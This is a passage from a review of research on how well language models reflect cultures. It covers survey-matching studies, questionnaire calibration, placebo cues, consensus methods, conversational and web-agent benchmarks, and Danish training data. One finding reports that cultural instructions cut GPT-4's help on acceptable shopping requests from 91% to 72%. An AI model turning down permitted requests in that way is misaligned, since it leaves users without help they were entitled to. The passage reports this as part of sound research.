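| Model | Matches the majority? | Error in the share choosing A | Chance of matching a person picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | Yes | 40 percentage points | 60% |
| Answers A 60% of the time and B 40% | Yes | None | 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) |
| Always answers B | No | 60 percentage points | 40% |

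The first model misses the distribution by 40 percentage points, but it scores higher than the second if the researcher compares its answers with those of individuals. Averages can also mislead, because on a five-point scale, a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 5 has the same average as one where everyone answers 3.

### Egyptians and Americans

In an early study, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers with those of individual people. They took 303 profiles of Egyptians from the World Values Survey and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They described each person to four models and asked the models 30 questions in English and Arabic, each in four wordings. A model's answer was the most common of five attempts. They left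 out cases where the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, because those cases could not show whether a model distinguished the two countries.

On average, the models gave the real American's answer 34% of the time and the real Egyptian's 27% of the time. GPT-3.5 matched the Egyptians better in Arabic (29%) than in English (23%). Prompting in the respondents' own language did not always help, though, since LLaMA-2 matched the Egyptians better in English and mT0-XXL matched the Americans better in Arabic. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that prompting in a country's language can significantly improve the match.

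It is hard to say how bad 27% is without knowing how well people would do. Two Egyptian women of the same age, class and education may well disagree about religion or politics, so even a perfect description of Egyptian opinion would not predict every individual's answers. Taking the most common of five attempts also pushes a model towards always answering A.

### Eight models and six countries

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model completed it 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each of China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They measured alignment by adding up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's published ones, so a smaller total means a closer match.

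When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models gave answers closest to the United States. Cultural prompting reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven of the eight. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792 points, or 24%. Luther and Brown report a fall of 31%, which comes from dividing by the smaller total. Llama 3.1's answers moved away from the target for five of the six countries.

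The results by country are less encouraging. The models' combined distance fell for India (22%), Japan (19%), China (17%) and the United States (13%), but rose for Iran (4%) and France (14%). Every model prompted to answer as a French person came closer to the United States than to France. The models were nearly as close to the United States when prompted as French (909 points) as when prompted as American (892). Some of the movement may therefore have little to do with the country in the prompt, and part of it might come from telling the models to answer as a person instead of as an AI assistant.

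The distances also have a flaw that comes from the questionnaire. Hofstede's formula for power distance is

35(*m*₀₇ − *m*₀₂) + 25(*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + *C*,

where *m*₀₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and *C* is a constant that the researcher chooses. Luther and Brown chose constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50. However, *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) points out that nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores, so the distance between a model and a country is not well defined.

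The researcher's choice of constant can change whether a model seems to improve. Suppose a country's published score is 60 and prompting moves a model from 40 to 50, which is 10 points closer. With a constant 30 points higher, the same answers would move the model from 70 to 80, which is 10 points further away. The finding that seven of eight models moved closer and the finding about France both depend on these constants.

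A researcher can subtract a model's scores when answering as an American from its scores when answering as a Saudi, then check whether the result resembles the real difference between the countries. Subtracting removes any constant offset shared by both sets of scores, which is why *Calibrated to Whom?* uses the Saudi–American difference as its benchmark.

The result can also depend heavily on a few questions. A one-point change in the average answer to one question moves a dimension's score by 25 to 40 points, and Luther and Brown attribute most of the variation in each dimension to one or two questions. The wording may matter as well. Luther and Brown altered each question slightly so that every model would answer. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), which used the same questionnaire, changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". Like the earlier question about claiming government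 benefits, the new version is a factual question about other people.

### Pictures in place of country names

Researchers can also use photographs to indicate which country's people a model should answer as. In *Beyond Words*, Yadav, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put World Values Survey questions to three sizes of the vision-language model LLaVA. They identified one of ten countries to the model either by name or with pictures of its food, landmarks, festivals and so on. They scored how closely the model's probabilities for each option matched the shares of people who chose it, with 1 being a perfect match.

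Replacing a country's name with pictures changed its average similarity by at most 0.03, up or down. For Nigeria, the 34-billion-parameter model's similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.68. The small effect is unsurprising, because Yadav and colleagues kept only pictures whose country LLaVA could identify and asked it to guess the place before answering. A picture of an Italian landmark therefore gave it much the same information as the word "Italy". The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, matched people less well than the 34-billion one in most countries.

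### Changing the form of the question

If a questionnaire measures something about a model, trivial changes to its form should not alter the result much. *Randomness, Not Representation* tests this assumption and two others on five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For the *stability* test, the researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the order of the scale ("very important" first or last) or whether the model replied with a number or with words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A change of format could therefore shift the answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

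Leaving out a neutral option had an even clearer effect. An earlier study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* repeated the comparison with a four-point scale that forced a preference, and GPT-4o again seemed to rank nationalities. When the scale included a fifth option for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

*Extrapolation* is the assumption that a model that matches a country on a few issues will match it on others. The researchers grouped 65 countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then again by fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the groups resembled the original ones barely more than chance would predict. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so the problem lies more with Hofstede's dimensions than with language models. If a model or a person matches Japanese answers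 about hierarchy at work, we can't assume that they will also match them on leisure.

The third test measured how well cultural prompts steer models. The researchers asked models to answer as people from 15 countries, then measured the distance between the models' answers and those of real people from each country. This distance was 6.1 times the average distance between the answers of people from different countries. After software optimised the prompt using real survey answers, it was still 1.9 times that average. On this measure, Japanese people's answers would be a better guide to Nigerian opinion than the answers of a model told to respond as a Nigerian.

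That comparison is probably too harsh. The human figures appear to summarise many people's answers, while each model was set to give its most likely reply and so chose one option. In the 60–40 example, with A scored as 0 and B as 1, the country's average is 0.4. A model that correctly picks the majority answer is 0.4 away, while a neighbouring country split 50–50 is 0.1 away. Some of the distance may come from comparing a single choice with an average. *Randomness, Not Representation* recommends that researchers register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results, but does not conclude that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

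### House numbers and favourite planets

Models also respond to cues that have nothing to do with culture, as Pawar and colleagues reported. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) compares testing only cultural cues to running a drug trial without a placebo. The study gave four models cues related to culture, such as a country, a personal name or a favourite food, and cues with little or no connection to it, such as a house number, a favourite planet or a programming language. Each type had 30 cues in five wordings, which came to 270,000 answers per model. The questions were about etiquette, inference, ethics and science, not values.

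In Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5, the irrelevant cues changed the answers about as much as the cultural ones did. Llama changed as many as 15 of 50 answers to science questions after a cultural cue, although the right answers are the same everywhere. Mentioning India changed 7 answers, and mentioning biryani changed 14. Llama also had to judge someone who picked a neighbour's prized roses. It called this acceptable when answering as a learner of the programming language Groovy, on the grounds that the sentence was grammatical, but unacceptable when answering as a learner of Java.

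GPT-4 was the exception and responded largely as one would hope. In their published abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues therefore limit their doubts to models that are unstable under arbitrary cues. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a similar check on GPT-4o and Claude. Demographic cues had more systematic effects than irrelevant ones, but some irrelevant cues produced larger changes.

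The type of demographic cue affects a model's responses even when the cue is relevant. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that models responded more similarly to two groups signalled by the same type of cue than to one group signalled by different types. A researcher who signals nationality with a name may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who states it directly.

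A model's sensitivity to irrelevant cues, such as a house number, cannot easily explain why its answers repeatedly move closer to India's when the prompt names India and closer to Japan's when it names Japan. Luther and Brown's study would be stronger if it included prompts with house numbers and checked whether naming Japan brings a model's answers closer to Japan's than naming India does.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

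Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked models to predict a survey's results rather than role-play. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as laughing or flirting, were in ten situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating for each society.

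The estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models also struggled to identify which societies were stricter. For a typical situation, the correlation between estimated and real ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Using the local language helped a little, but no model recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whose residents had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

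The weak correlation is the more serious problem. Estimates that cannot tell societies apart should stay close together. With a correlation of 0.3, the estimates with the smallest squared error would vary only about 0.3 times as much as the real ratings. The models' estimates already varied 0.43 to 0.49 times as much, so increasing their variation without improving the correlation would not help.

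Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth, the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with the real survey data, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness. The default ratings were therefore closer to the models' estimates for the United States than to actual American responses.

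The study cannot show whether the models lack information about other societies or fail to use it. Arif and colleagues found some relevant information inside Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They compared how similar each model's internal representations of 43 countries were with how similar those countries' World Values Survey answers were. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.52, and geography did not fully explain them.

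### Finding a consensus without an answer key

A country's average answer may describe a view that most people share or a midpoint between two camps. *Cultural consensus theory*, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and colleagues introduced in 1986, is a method for telling these cases apart. Suppose an anthropologist wants to learn the rules for giving red envelopes in Guangzhou and has no answer key. Residents who know the rules should agree with one another because they draw on the same knowledge, while those who guess will agree with nobody in particular. The anthropologist can therefore infer the shared answers from the pattern of agreement:

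1. Ask everyone the same questions and calculate the correlation between each pair of people's answers.
2. Put the correlations in a table and calculate its *eigenvalues*. The first is the strength of the pattern that accounts for the most agreement, and the second is the strength of the next pattern.
3. Check whether one pattern dominates. If the first eigenvalue is at least about three times the second, researchers usually conclude that there is a single consensus.
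4. Give each person a *competence* score for how closely they follow the main pattern, and average the answers with more weight on the competent people.

Here are two invented groups of ten people.

| | One loose consensus | Two camps of five |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people | 0.3 for every pair | 0.6 within a camp, 0 between camps |
| First eigenvalue | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.7 | 3.4 |
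| First divided by second | 5.3 | 1 |
| Share of variation explained by the first pattern | 37% | 34% |

The ratio separates the groups clearly, but the share explained by the first pattern is almost the same across them. "Competence" here means agreement with the group, so a well-informed person who disagrees with the group would get a low score.

### Ten models as respondents

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, August 2026) applied this theory to ten models, ten countries and 12 domains of the World Values Survey, such as religious values and perceptions of corruption. Five of the countries are ethnically diverse (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five are less diverse (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). The models included GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 120B and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model answered 146 questions under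 six prompts, which gave 60 sets of answers per country.

Pothugunta and Lalor calculated consensus answers separately for people and for models and compared the two sets. They then compared the share of variation that the first pattern explained in each group. The models agreed with each other more than people did in 10 of the 12 domains in the diverse countries, and in 8 of the 12 in the others. The table shows four domains. A positive figure for extra agreement means that the models agreed more than people did.

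| Domain | Same consensus answer, diverse / less diverse countries | Extra agreement among models, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +17 / +18 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 80% / 88% | +23 / +12 |
| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +20 / +15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −3 / −31 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly reached the same answers as people but with less disagreement. On science and technology, they agreed with one another but not with people. The sample questions for happiness and well-being are about hardship, such as how often the respondent's family had gone without enough food in the past year. In the less diverse countries, people's answers to these questions formed a much stronger pattern than the models'.

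The design makes high agreement among the models likely. The 60 sets of answers come from ten models that each answered six times, and half of the models belong to the Qwen family. The sets are therefore not independent, and those from the same model are likely to be similar. However, Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed each prompt separately, and found that the domain and the type of country mattered more than the wording.

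Most of the prompts also asked how "someone from" the country would answer. A model that gives the typical Peruvian answer is doing what the prompt asked, and ten well-informed Peruvians would probably agree more about what is typical in Peru than about their own opinions. A fairer comparison would ask people, like the models, how someone from their country would answer.

The scoring is also stricter for some topics than others. To count as correct, the models' consensus answer must round to the same whole number as the people's, which is harder on the ten-point scale used for science than on the four-point scale used for corruption. The study also compares the share of variation explained by the first pattern instead of testing the ratio of eigenvalues for each group, so it may not distinguish a real consensus from a split into two camps. Its results are good evidence that a panel of models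 is a poor substitute for a varied sample of people, but weaker evidence that any individual model lacks information about how people's answers vary.

### Matching answers without knowing the reasons

A model could match a country's survey results without any information about why people gave those answers, even if it had not memorised the published results. Two people may both call religion very important, one because prayer comforts her and the other because his congregation pays for funerals and runs the local school. If the state took over the school and the funerals, his answer might change, but hers probably would not. A model whose only information is that 80% of people in their town chose "very important" has no basis for predicting that difference.

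People from different countries can give the same answer for different reasons. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to respond to realistic dilemmas and rank the values behind each response. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean mainly wanted information to be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant stressed public safety and social order. A questionnaire would record the same answer for both, but they would probably disagree about a true report that might cause panic.

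Questionnaires are also a weak guide to which values the same people put first in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher in a dilemma. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the error may come from the language model that matched people's own lists of values to the questionnaire's categories. Still, a model that reproduced someone's questionnaire perfectly might be poor at predicting what that person would do.

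Cultural prompting brought models closer to the participants' values in this study too, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones. In nearly every culture, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what the participants themselves believed. This fits the idea that models learn a culture's public reputation better than its members' private views, though participants' ideas about their community could also be outdated or stereotyped.

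Failing to match the answers does not show that a model misses the reasons either. A lifelong Lagos resident may be able to explain why her neighbours pray without knowing whether 80% or 95% of them would tick "very important". Surveys can show whether a model accurately predicts how opinion is distributed, which is useful for forecasting a poll or noticing that a country is divided. To find out whether it captures the reasons, a tester would have to change the circumstances behind an answer, as with the school and the funerals, and compare the model's predictions with what people in that town say they would do.

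## Proposals to test culture as practice instead of facts

Several researchers think culture is what people do with one another, so a test should put the model in a social situation and see how it behaves. They object to questionnaires about values and quizzes about customs because both treat a culture as a list of answers that a researcher can write down in advance. They are largely right about what such lists leave out, but their own tests are harder to score, and most still use written lists of norms as their standard.

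### Why a list of customs may amount to stereotypes

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, give the fullest version of the argument. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people express identity through language, and reason roughly as follows:

1. People create culture by interacting. In one recorded exchange, a Latina student, Lupe, asks a rival in Spanish what she is looking at. The rival, Patricia, retorts that Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that". Both treat Spanish as a mark of being Mexican, and their quarrel strengthens the link.
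2. Ways of speaking point to social identities, which linguists call *indexicality*. Someone who says "pop" instead of "soda" may reveal that she comes from the American Midwest.
3. People notice these links and talk about them. "Midwesterners say pop" is a piece of cultural knowledge in its own right, separate from the habit. The linguist William Labov used the word *stereotype* for a form of speech that people comment on in this way.
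4. Many cultural datasets consist of such comments. Researchers search social media for statements of the form "in this group, people widely accept this belief". The writer may be a traveller describing culture shock.
5. A model that learns these statements therefore learns how the writers see the group. It learns about the group's own practices only incidentally.

Datasets of this kind leave out whatever people do without mentioning it, which is most of what Hall called informal culture. They can also go out of date. For example, Pittsburghers' reputation for being unpretentious and hospitable goes back to the city's industrial working class, but many residents now work in health care or universities. In 14% of the 57 papers on culture that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers acknowledged that they might have collected stereotypes as knowledge.

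The last step is weaker than it sounds, because a stereotype in Labov's sense can be true. Many Midwesterners do say "pop", for example. The argument shows that collected statements are selective and reflect their writers' point of view, but not that they are false. Zhou and colleagues accept that such datasets can still be useful.

### Interactions in the training text

The argument is also about datasets of statements, but language models train on many other kinds of text. Comment threads, novels and film scripts contain people teasing, correcting and apologising to one another. A thread in which relatives argue over whether a newly married cousin must now give red envelopes is closer to Lupe's quarrel than to an encyclopaedia entry. Zhou and colleagues themselves recommend comment threads for studying how people enforce and contest norms. But text leaves out posture, make-up and tone of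 voice, and often the history between the speakers. Someone who read only Lupe and Patricia's two lines would not know that they belonged to rival gangs. A model may therefore have learned some practices from text and missed others, and testers have to find out which.

Some facts also seem necessary for any cultural competence, though learning them may not be enough. Patricia's retort makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know that Spanish can signal Mexican identity. *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Context Grounding of Conversations* (2024) provides modest experimental evidence that learning stated facts can contribute to competence. The project used language models and human reviewers to add descriptions of cultural norms to conversations in one language. The descriptions improved models' understanding of the conversations, even though close to 10% of the data still contained errors.

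### Localisation for particular users

Zhou and colleagues think that culturally competent systems are a long way off, and suggest that much current work should aim instead for *localisation*, the software industry's term for adapting a product to its users. This requires developers to say what the application does, who its users are and how it should behave.

For a health chatbot, patients' medical literacy may matter more than their country. A recipe app can offer local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health chatbot that adapts its advice to a patient's presumed culture could stereotype the patient.

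This proposal makes claims easier to check, because a developer can test a recipe app on recipes. It is less helpful for a general chatbot, whose users may ask about recipes, funerals and job interviews. It also still depends on facts, since the recipe app needs a correct list of ingredient substitutes.

### Culture in tests that are not about culture

In *Culture is Everywhere*, Oh, Cha and colleagues criticize what they call the "trivia-centered paradigm" for a different reason. They accept that cultural facts matter, but argue that researchers look for culture only in tasks with "culture" in the name. Writing an email, for example, is usually treated as a test of general ability. In Korea, an email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather, but few benchmarks check for this. Korean also has levels of speech that reflect social rank. One user complained online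 that ChatGPT had suddenly started addressing them informally, which they found a bit offensive from something that was supposed to be an assistant.

Scoring can also carry cultural assumptions. Chinese and Japanese raters tend to choose the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily give high scores, so the same average can reflect different levels of satisfaction. A language model used as a judge adds cultural assumptions of its own.

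*Culture is Everywhere* is a position paper, and its examples do not show how often models make such mistakes. Some of the examples would be easy to test. A researcher could ask several models for an email to a Korean department head and have Korean office workers mark the drafts.

### Twitches and winks

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, want models to produce "thick outputs". They adapt the idea of thick description, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz illustrated with a twitch and a wink. Both are the same eyelid movement, but only the wink is a message. Likewise, an aunt who hands a red envelope to her married niece may not have heard about the wedding, or she may know and be teasing her. A model that has only the rule for who gives envelopes to whom would describe both as mistakes.

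Orlowski and colleagues hold that a culturally aligned model must represent a suitably limited cultural context, be able to express layers of meaning, and give an answer that fits what the user's prompt implies. Because the last condition depends on the prompt, they conclude that alignment exists only in individual interactions and that general benchmarks cannot establish it. They recommend ethnographic study of real use and feedback from culturally diverse users.

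That conclusion goes too far. Whether a joke works also depends on the occasion, yet some comedians are reliably funnier than others. Developers need to predict how a model will behave in future conversations, and a good sample of past ones can help. Orlowski and colleagues also report no experiment and give no rule for telling a thick answer from a merely wordy one, such as GPT-4o's unexplained use of *qiyun shengdong* in its essay on a Song landscape.

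### Choosing what to say next

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these ideas into a test. It combines six situations, such as giving criticism or offering food, with eight relationships, such as boss and employee, to make 48 short conversations. In one, an employee asks for comments on a slide deck. The boss's five possible replies range from a suggestion that it "might benefit" from less text to a complaint that it is "horribly text-cluttered". OpenAI's o3 wrote the conversations, and the researchers checked every reply.

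Three people from each of eight countries chose the most appropriate reply in their culture. The researchers accepted replies within 0.674 standard deviations of the mean choice, a range that would cover the middle half of the choices if they were normally distributed. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 64% for both the United States and the Netherlands, 52% for Japan and 49% for India.

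These scores are hard to interpret without a chance level, which Havaldar and colleagues do not report. If the three annotators choose replies 1, 2 and 3, all three count as correct, and a random guess is right 60% of the time. If they all choose the same reply, a random guess is right 20% of the time. The test is therefore easier for countries whose annotators disagree. The range can also include replies that nobody chose. If two annotators pick reply 1 and the third picks reply 5, the range after rounding is 1 to 4, so replies 2, 3 and 4 count as correct. With 48 conversations, a single model's score also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

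The test is still multiple choice, and the prompt includes the country's name. Because everything is in English, the test cannot cover Korean speech levels.

### Helping a user over several turns

*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test in which models write their own replies. It had 18 models assist simulated users from ten East and Southeast Asian countries, in 14,610 conversations per model, half in English and half in a local language. In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel. The assistant sees only his messages, but a judge also sees a list of criteria and taboos, such as burning incense indoors at a hotel banquet.

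GPT-5 mini scored highest for the quality of its help, with 4.28 out of 5 to GPT-5.4's 4.11. However, GPT-5 mini also played the users and acted as judge. Tan and colleagues compared its judgements with those of 42 human annotators. It came within one point of the human consensus 90% of the time, while pairs of humans came within one point of each other 88% of the time. This suggests that the judge is generally reliable, but a slight bias towards its own style could still explain its lead. Under the same judge, GPT-5.4 avoided all the hidden taboos and safety problems in 91% of conversations, compared with 88% for GPT-5 mini.

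It is also unclear how much of the score concerns culture. The criteria for the tea ceremony include a checklist of start and end times, which any competent assistant would provide. Adding cultural friction or taboos to the scenarios lowered the models' scores by only 0.04 to 0.08 points.

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to Zhou and colleagues' view of culture. A model repeatedly meets a character from China, France, Japan, New Zealand or Saudi Arabia and tries to get something from the character, who agrees only if the model follows unstated norms. The model therefore has to learn from the character's reactions. Yet the norms in the test's 1,264 scenarios come from CultureForest's written norms and from CultureBank, a collection mined from online discussion and one of the datasets Zhou and colleagues have in mind when they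 write about stereotypes. A test like this can therefore resemble practice but still reward the model for matching a list of norms.

### Shopping for an unsuitable gift

An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, for instance on a website. *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents notice when a request breaks a norm. In a typical request, a user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. The benchmark has 618 requests that break a norm and 607 acceptable ones, covering shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. Three native speakers per country checked the norms.

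The table shows how often models recognised the problem, first for shopping and then for forums.

| Model | Ordinary chat | Web agent | Web agent with cultural instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% / 57% | 8% / 8% | 26% / 51% |
| GPT-4 | 22% / 47% | 5% / 6% | 32% / 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% / 51% | 12% / 9% | 45% / 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% / 53% | 3% / 1% | 10% / 27% |

The same models noticed far more in chat than as agents, so missing knowledge cannot explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents pick out the keywords they need for the task and overlook the rest. The instructions and examples restored most of the awareness, as the instruction to consider the user's background did in the units experiment. But they also lowered GPT-4's rate of helpful responses to acceptable shopping requests from 91% to 72%.

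In another 622 cases, the web page itself showed the agent unsuitable items or misleading comments. For example, an agent looking for a baby gift saw only ticking clocks. GPT-4o chose an unsuitable item 46% of the time and relied on misleading forum comments 57% of the time. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra cultural training chose unsuitable items only 7% of the time, but this is not necessarily a good sign, because the researchers found that such models often just searched for a phrase or gave up.

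These agents did poorly even on ordinary web tasks, of which GPT-4o completed under 10%, so the exact rates may not be a good guide to current agents. The most useful part of the design is the comparison between chat and agent, which researchers could repeat with any new model.

### Questions that leave out the country

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, kept factual questions but made them harder. Under their April 2026 guidelines, each question should have one short answer that anyone who grew up in Portugal would know. It should not mention Portugal, because people talking among themselves don't name their own country. Ideally, ChatGPT should get it wrong. One example is "In what year did the republican revolution take place?"

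Nine Portuguese students wrote questions, of which 327 passed review. For comparison, the team adapted 232 questions from BLEnD. They tested models on both sets, with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

| Model | New questions, without → with instruction | BLEnD-style questions, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% → 78% | 55% → 55% |
| Gervásio 70B | 40% → 61% | 52% → 53% |
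| Llama 70B | 26% → 63% | 50% → 51% |

Gervásio is a version of Llama with further training for European Portuguese. Branco and colleagues emphasise that the two models' scores differ by 14 points on the new questions, compared with two on the BLEnD-style set. But the gap between the smaller 8-billion-parameter versions is under two points on both sets.

The instruction closes the large gap and puts Llama slightly ahead. Gervásio's advantage therefore came from treating users as Portuguese by default, not from greater knowledge of Portugal. That default is useful in Lisbon but less useful in São Paulo, where the natural answer to the question about the republic is 1889 instead of 1910. Branco and colleagues consider the instruction a crutch that inflates scores. Reporting both scores is better, because the score with the instruction measures a model's knowledge, while the score without it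 measures the model's default assumptions about the speaker.

### What people in nine countries consider important

In *Cultural Authenticity*, also published in April, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) asked whether models emphasise what people themselves find important. They used answers to an open-ended survey question about the most important parts of the respondent's culture, collected in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea. A language model sorted the answers into 11 aspects, such as cuisine, customs and values. They then collected 425 descriptions of each country from each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and sorted those too.

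Architecture and physical spaces, including temples and shrines, made up 45% of the labels for people's answers on average. Customs made up 14%, cuisine 7%, and values, norms and beliefs 7%. The models' answers were spread much more evenly across categories. GPT-4o and Claude also matched people's priorities less closely for countries culturally further from the United States.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compare the models to tourists who miss the deeper life of a culture. Their figures fit this comparison poorly, because the people surveyed mentioned buildings and places far more often than values. The models' even spread across the 11 aspects may also come from the method. Models wrote long descriptions, while respondents typically wrote a line or two, and each aspect counted once however briefly the model mentioned it. A description that mentions all 11 aspects gives each a share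 of 9%. People and models also answered different questions, since many of the models' prompts were requests for information or written content.

The three models' errors correlated with one another at about 0.97, which the researchers take as evidence of a shared bias in training. But they calculated every error by subtracting the same human figures. Any three models that gave roughly equal weight to everything would fall far short of the human figure for architecture, and their errors would look almost identical.

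### The costs, and the case for keeping factual tests

Careful tests of practice tend to be small. Havaldar and colleagues used only 48 conversations so that they could read every reply. Tan and colleagues tested thousands by using a language model as both the user and the judge, so their results depend on how well that model represents, for example, a Malaysian father.

Grading is also open to dispute, because people from the same culture disagree about what to do. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants chose between a cultural expectation and a personal preference. They were most divided about scenarios set in their own country, where they often recognised the expectation but felt free to ignore it. A grader who treats the expectation as the only correct answer would mark many locals' answers wrong.

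Conversational tests also make models harder to compare, because the user's next message depends on the model's last one, so no two models face quite the same test. The judge in *CultureConverse* rated the plausibility of the scenarios between 2.8 and 3.8 out of 5 depending on which model was assisting, and Tan and colleagues conclude that weak assistants can distort the conversation. Results from localised tests are even harder to compare, since scores for a recipe app in Singapore and a health chatbot in Lagos are not on the same scale.

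Factual questions take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. Researchers can give every model the same ones and score them separately from questions on which people differ. *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025) proposes this separate scoring for communities in the United States, following the Korean benchmark KorNAT. A model would earn full marks for a correct fact, but its score on a values question would be the share of people who gave the same answer. The highest possible score on the values questions would therefore be well below 100%, so a single combined score would be misleading.

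Factual questions also help explain failures in practice. If an agent buys the ticking clock, asking it whether a clock is a suitable present in China would help show whether it lacked the fact or failed to use it.

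## Training models on cultural material

A user can put a missing fact in the prompt, but training changes the model for every later conversation. Pawar and colleagues left open whether training on cultural material gives models cultural knowledge or only teaches them surface features of the data. A model that improves only on questions like the ones it trained on may have learned little more than how to answer those questions. Improvement on new formats, new situations and cultures missing from the training data is better evidence of cultural knowledge, although practice at answering multiple-choice questions can also improve a model's results on a new culture.

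### Danish text and Danish judges

For *DAKULTUR* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025), 63 people wrote prompts that required some understanding of Danish culture. Three models answered each prompt, and the participant gave each answer a thumbs up or down. Five other Danish speakers then removed prompts that did not depend on Danish culture, which left 1,038 prompt-answer pairs, or about 346 prompts.

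All three models came from Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and trained on the same instructions and replies, machine-translated into Danish. Before that, only SnakModel trained on a large amount of original Danish text.

| Model | Original Danish text | Danish proverbs (score) | Citizenship tests (score) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | No | 49.1 | 58.5 | 13.9% |
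| Llama 2 chat | No | 57.3 | 55.6 | 15.0% |
| SnakModel | Yes | 71.1 | 71.9 | 42.4% |

SnakModel started from the base version, so the first and last rows differ only in the Danish text, which roughly tripled the acceptance rate. The translated instructions were enough to make the models reply in Danish, but a translated example keeps its original subject. One participant asked whether a cyclist may turn left at a traffic light, and a translated American driving question would not help a model answer that. The translated instructions raised the base model's proverb score by about ten points but its citizenship score by less than one.

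Better Danish may explain part of SnakModel's gain, because the Danish text added 17 points on judging whether sentences were grammatical. However, participants rejected answers for being wrong or incomplete, and almost never for their language. The Danish text also added 22 points on proverbs and 13 on citizenship, but less than a point on summarisation, commonsense reasoning and general question answering.

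Acceptance shows that one Dane found the answer satisfactory. Most prompts were direct requests for knowledge, and few described a dilemma. For example, one participant asked what you do with a single 25-year-old. The traditional answer is to cover the person in cinnamon, which a model could repeat from one web page. To test reasoning, the participant could have asked whether colleagues should do this to someone who moved from Spain last week. Rejections are also ambiguous. In one example, a model answered that the easiest way to get around Copenhagen is "to have a bike", and a participant commented that this was not possible for everyone.

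The prompts were new to the models and came from ordinary speakers, so SnakModel's improvement extended beyond familiar wording. The improvement was larger for lifestyle and norms than for trivia, geography and politics. But the study tested few new situations and only one culture, and participants still rejected more than half of SnakModel's answers.

### Learning from native speakers' preferences

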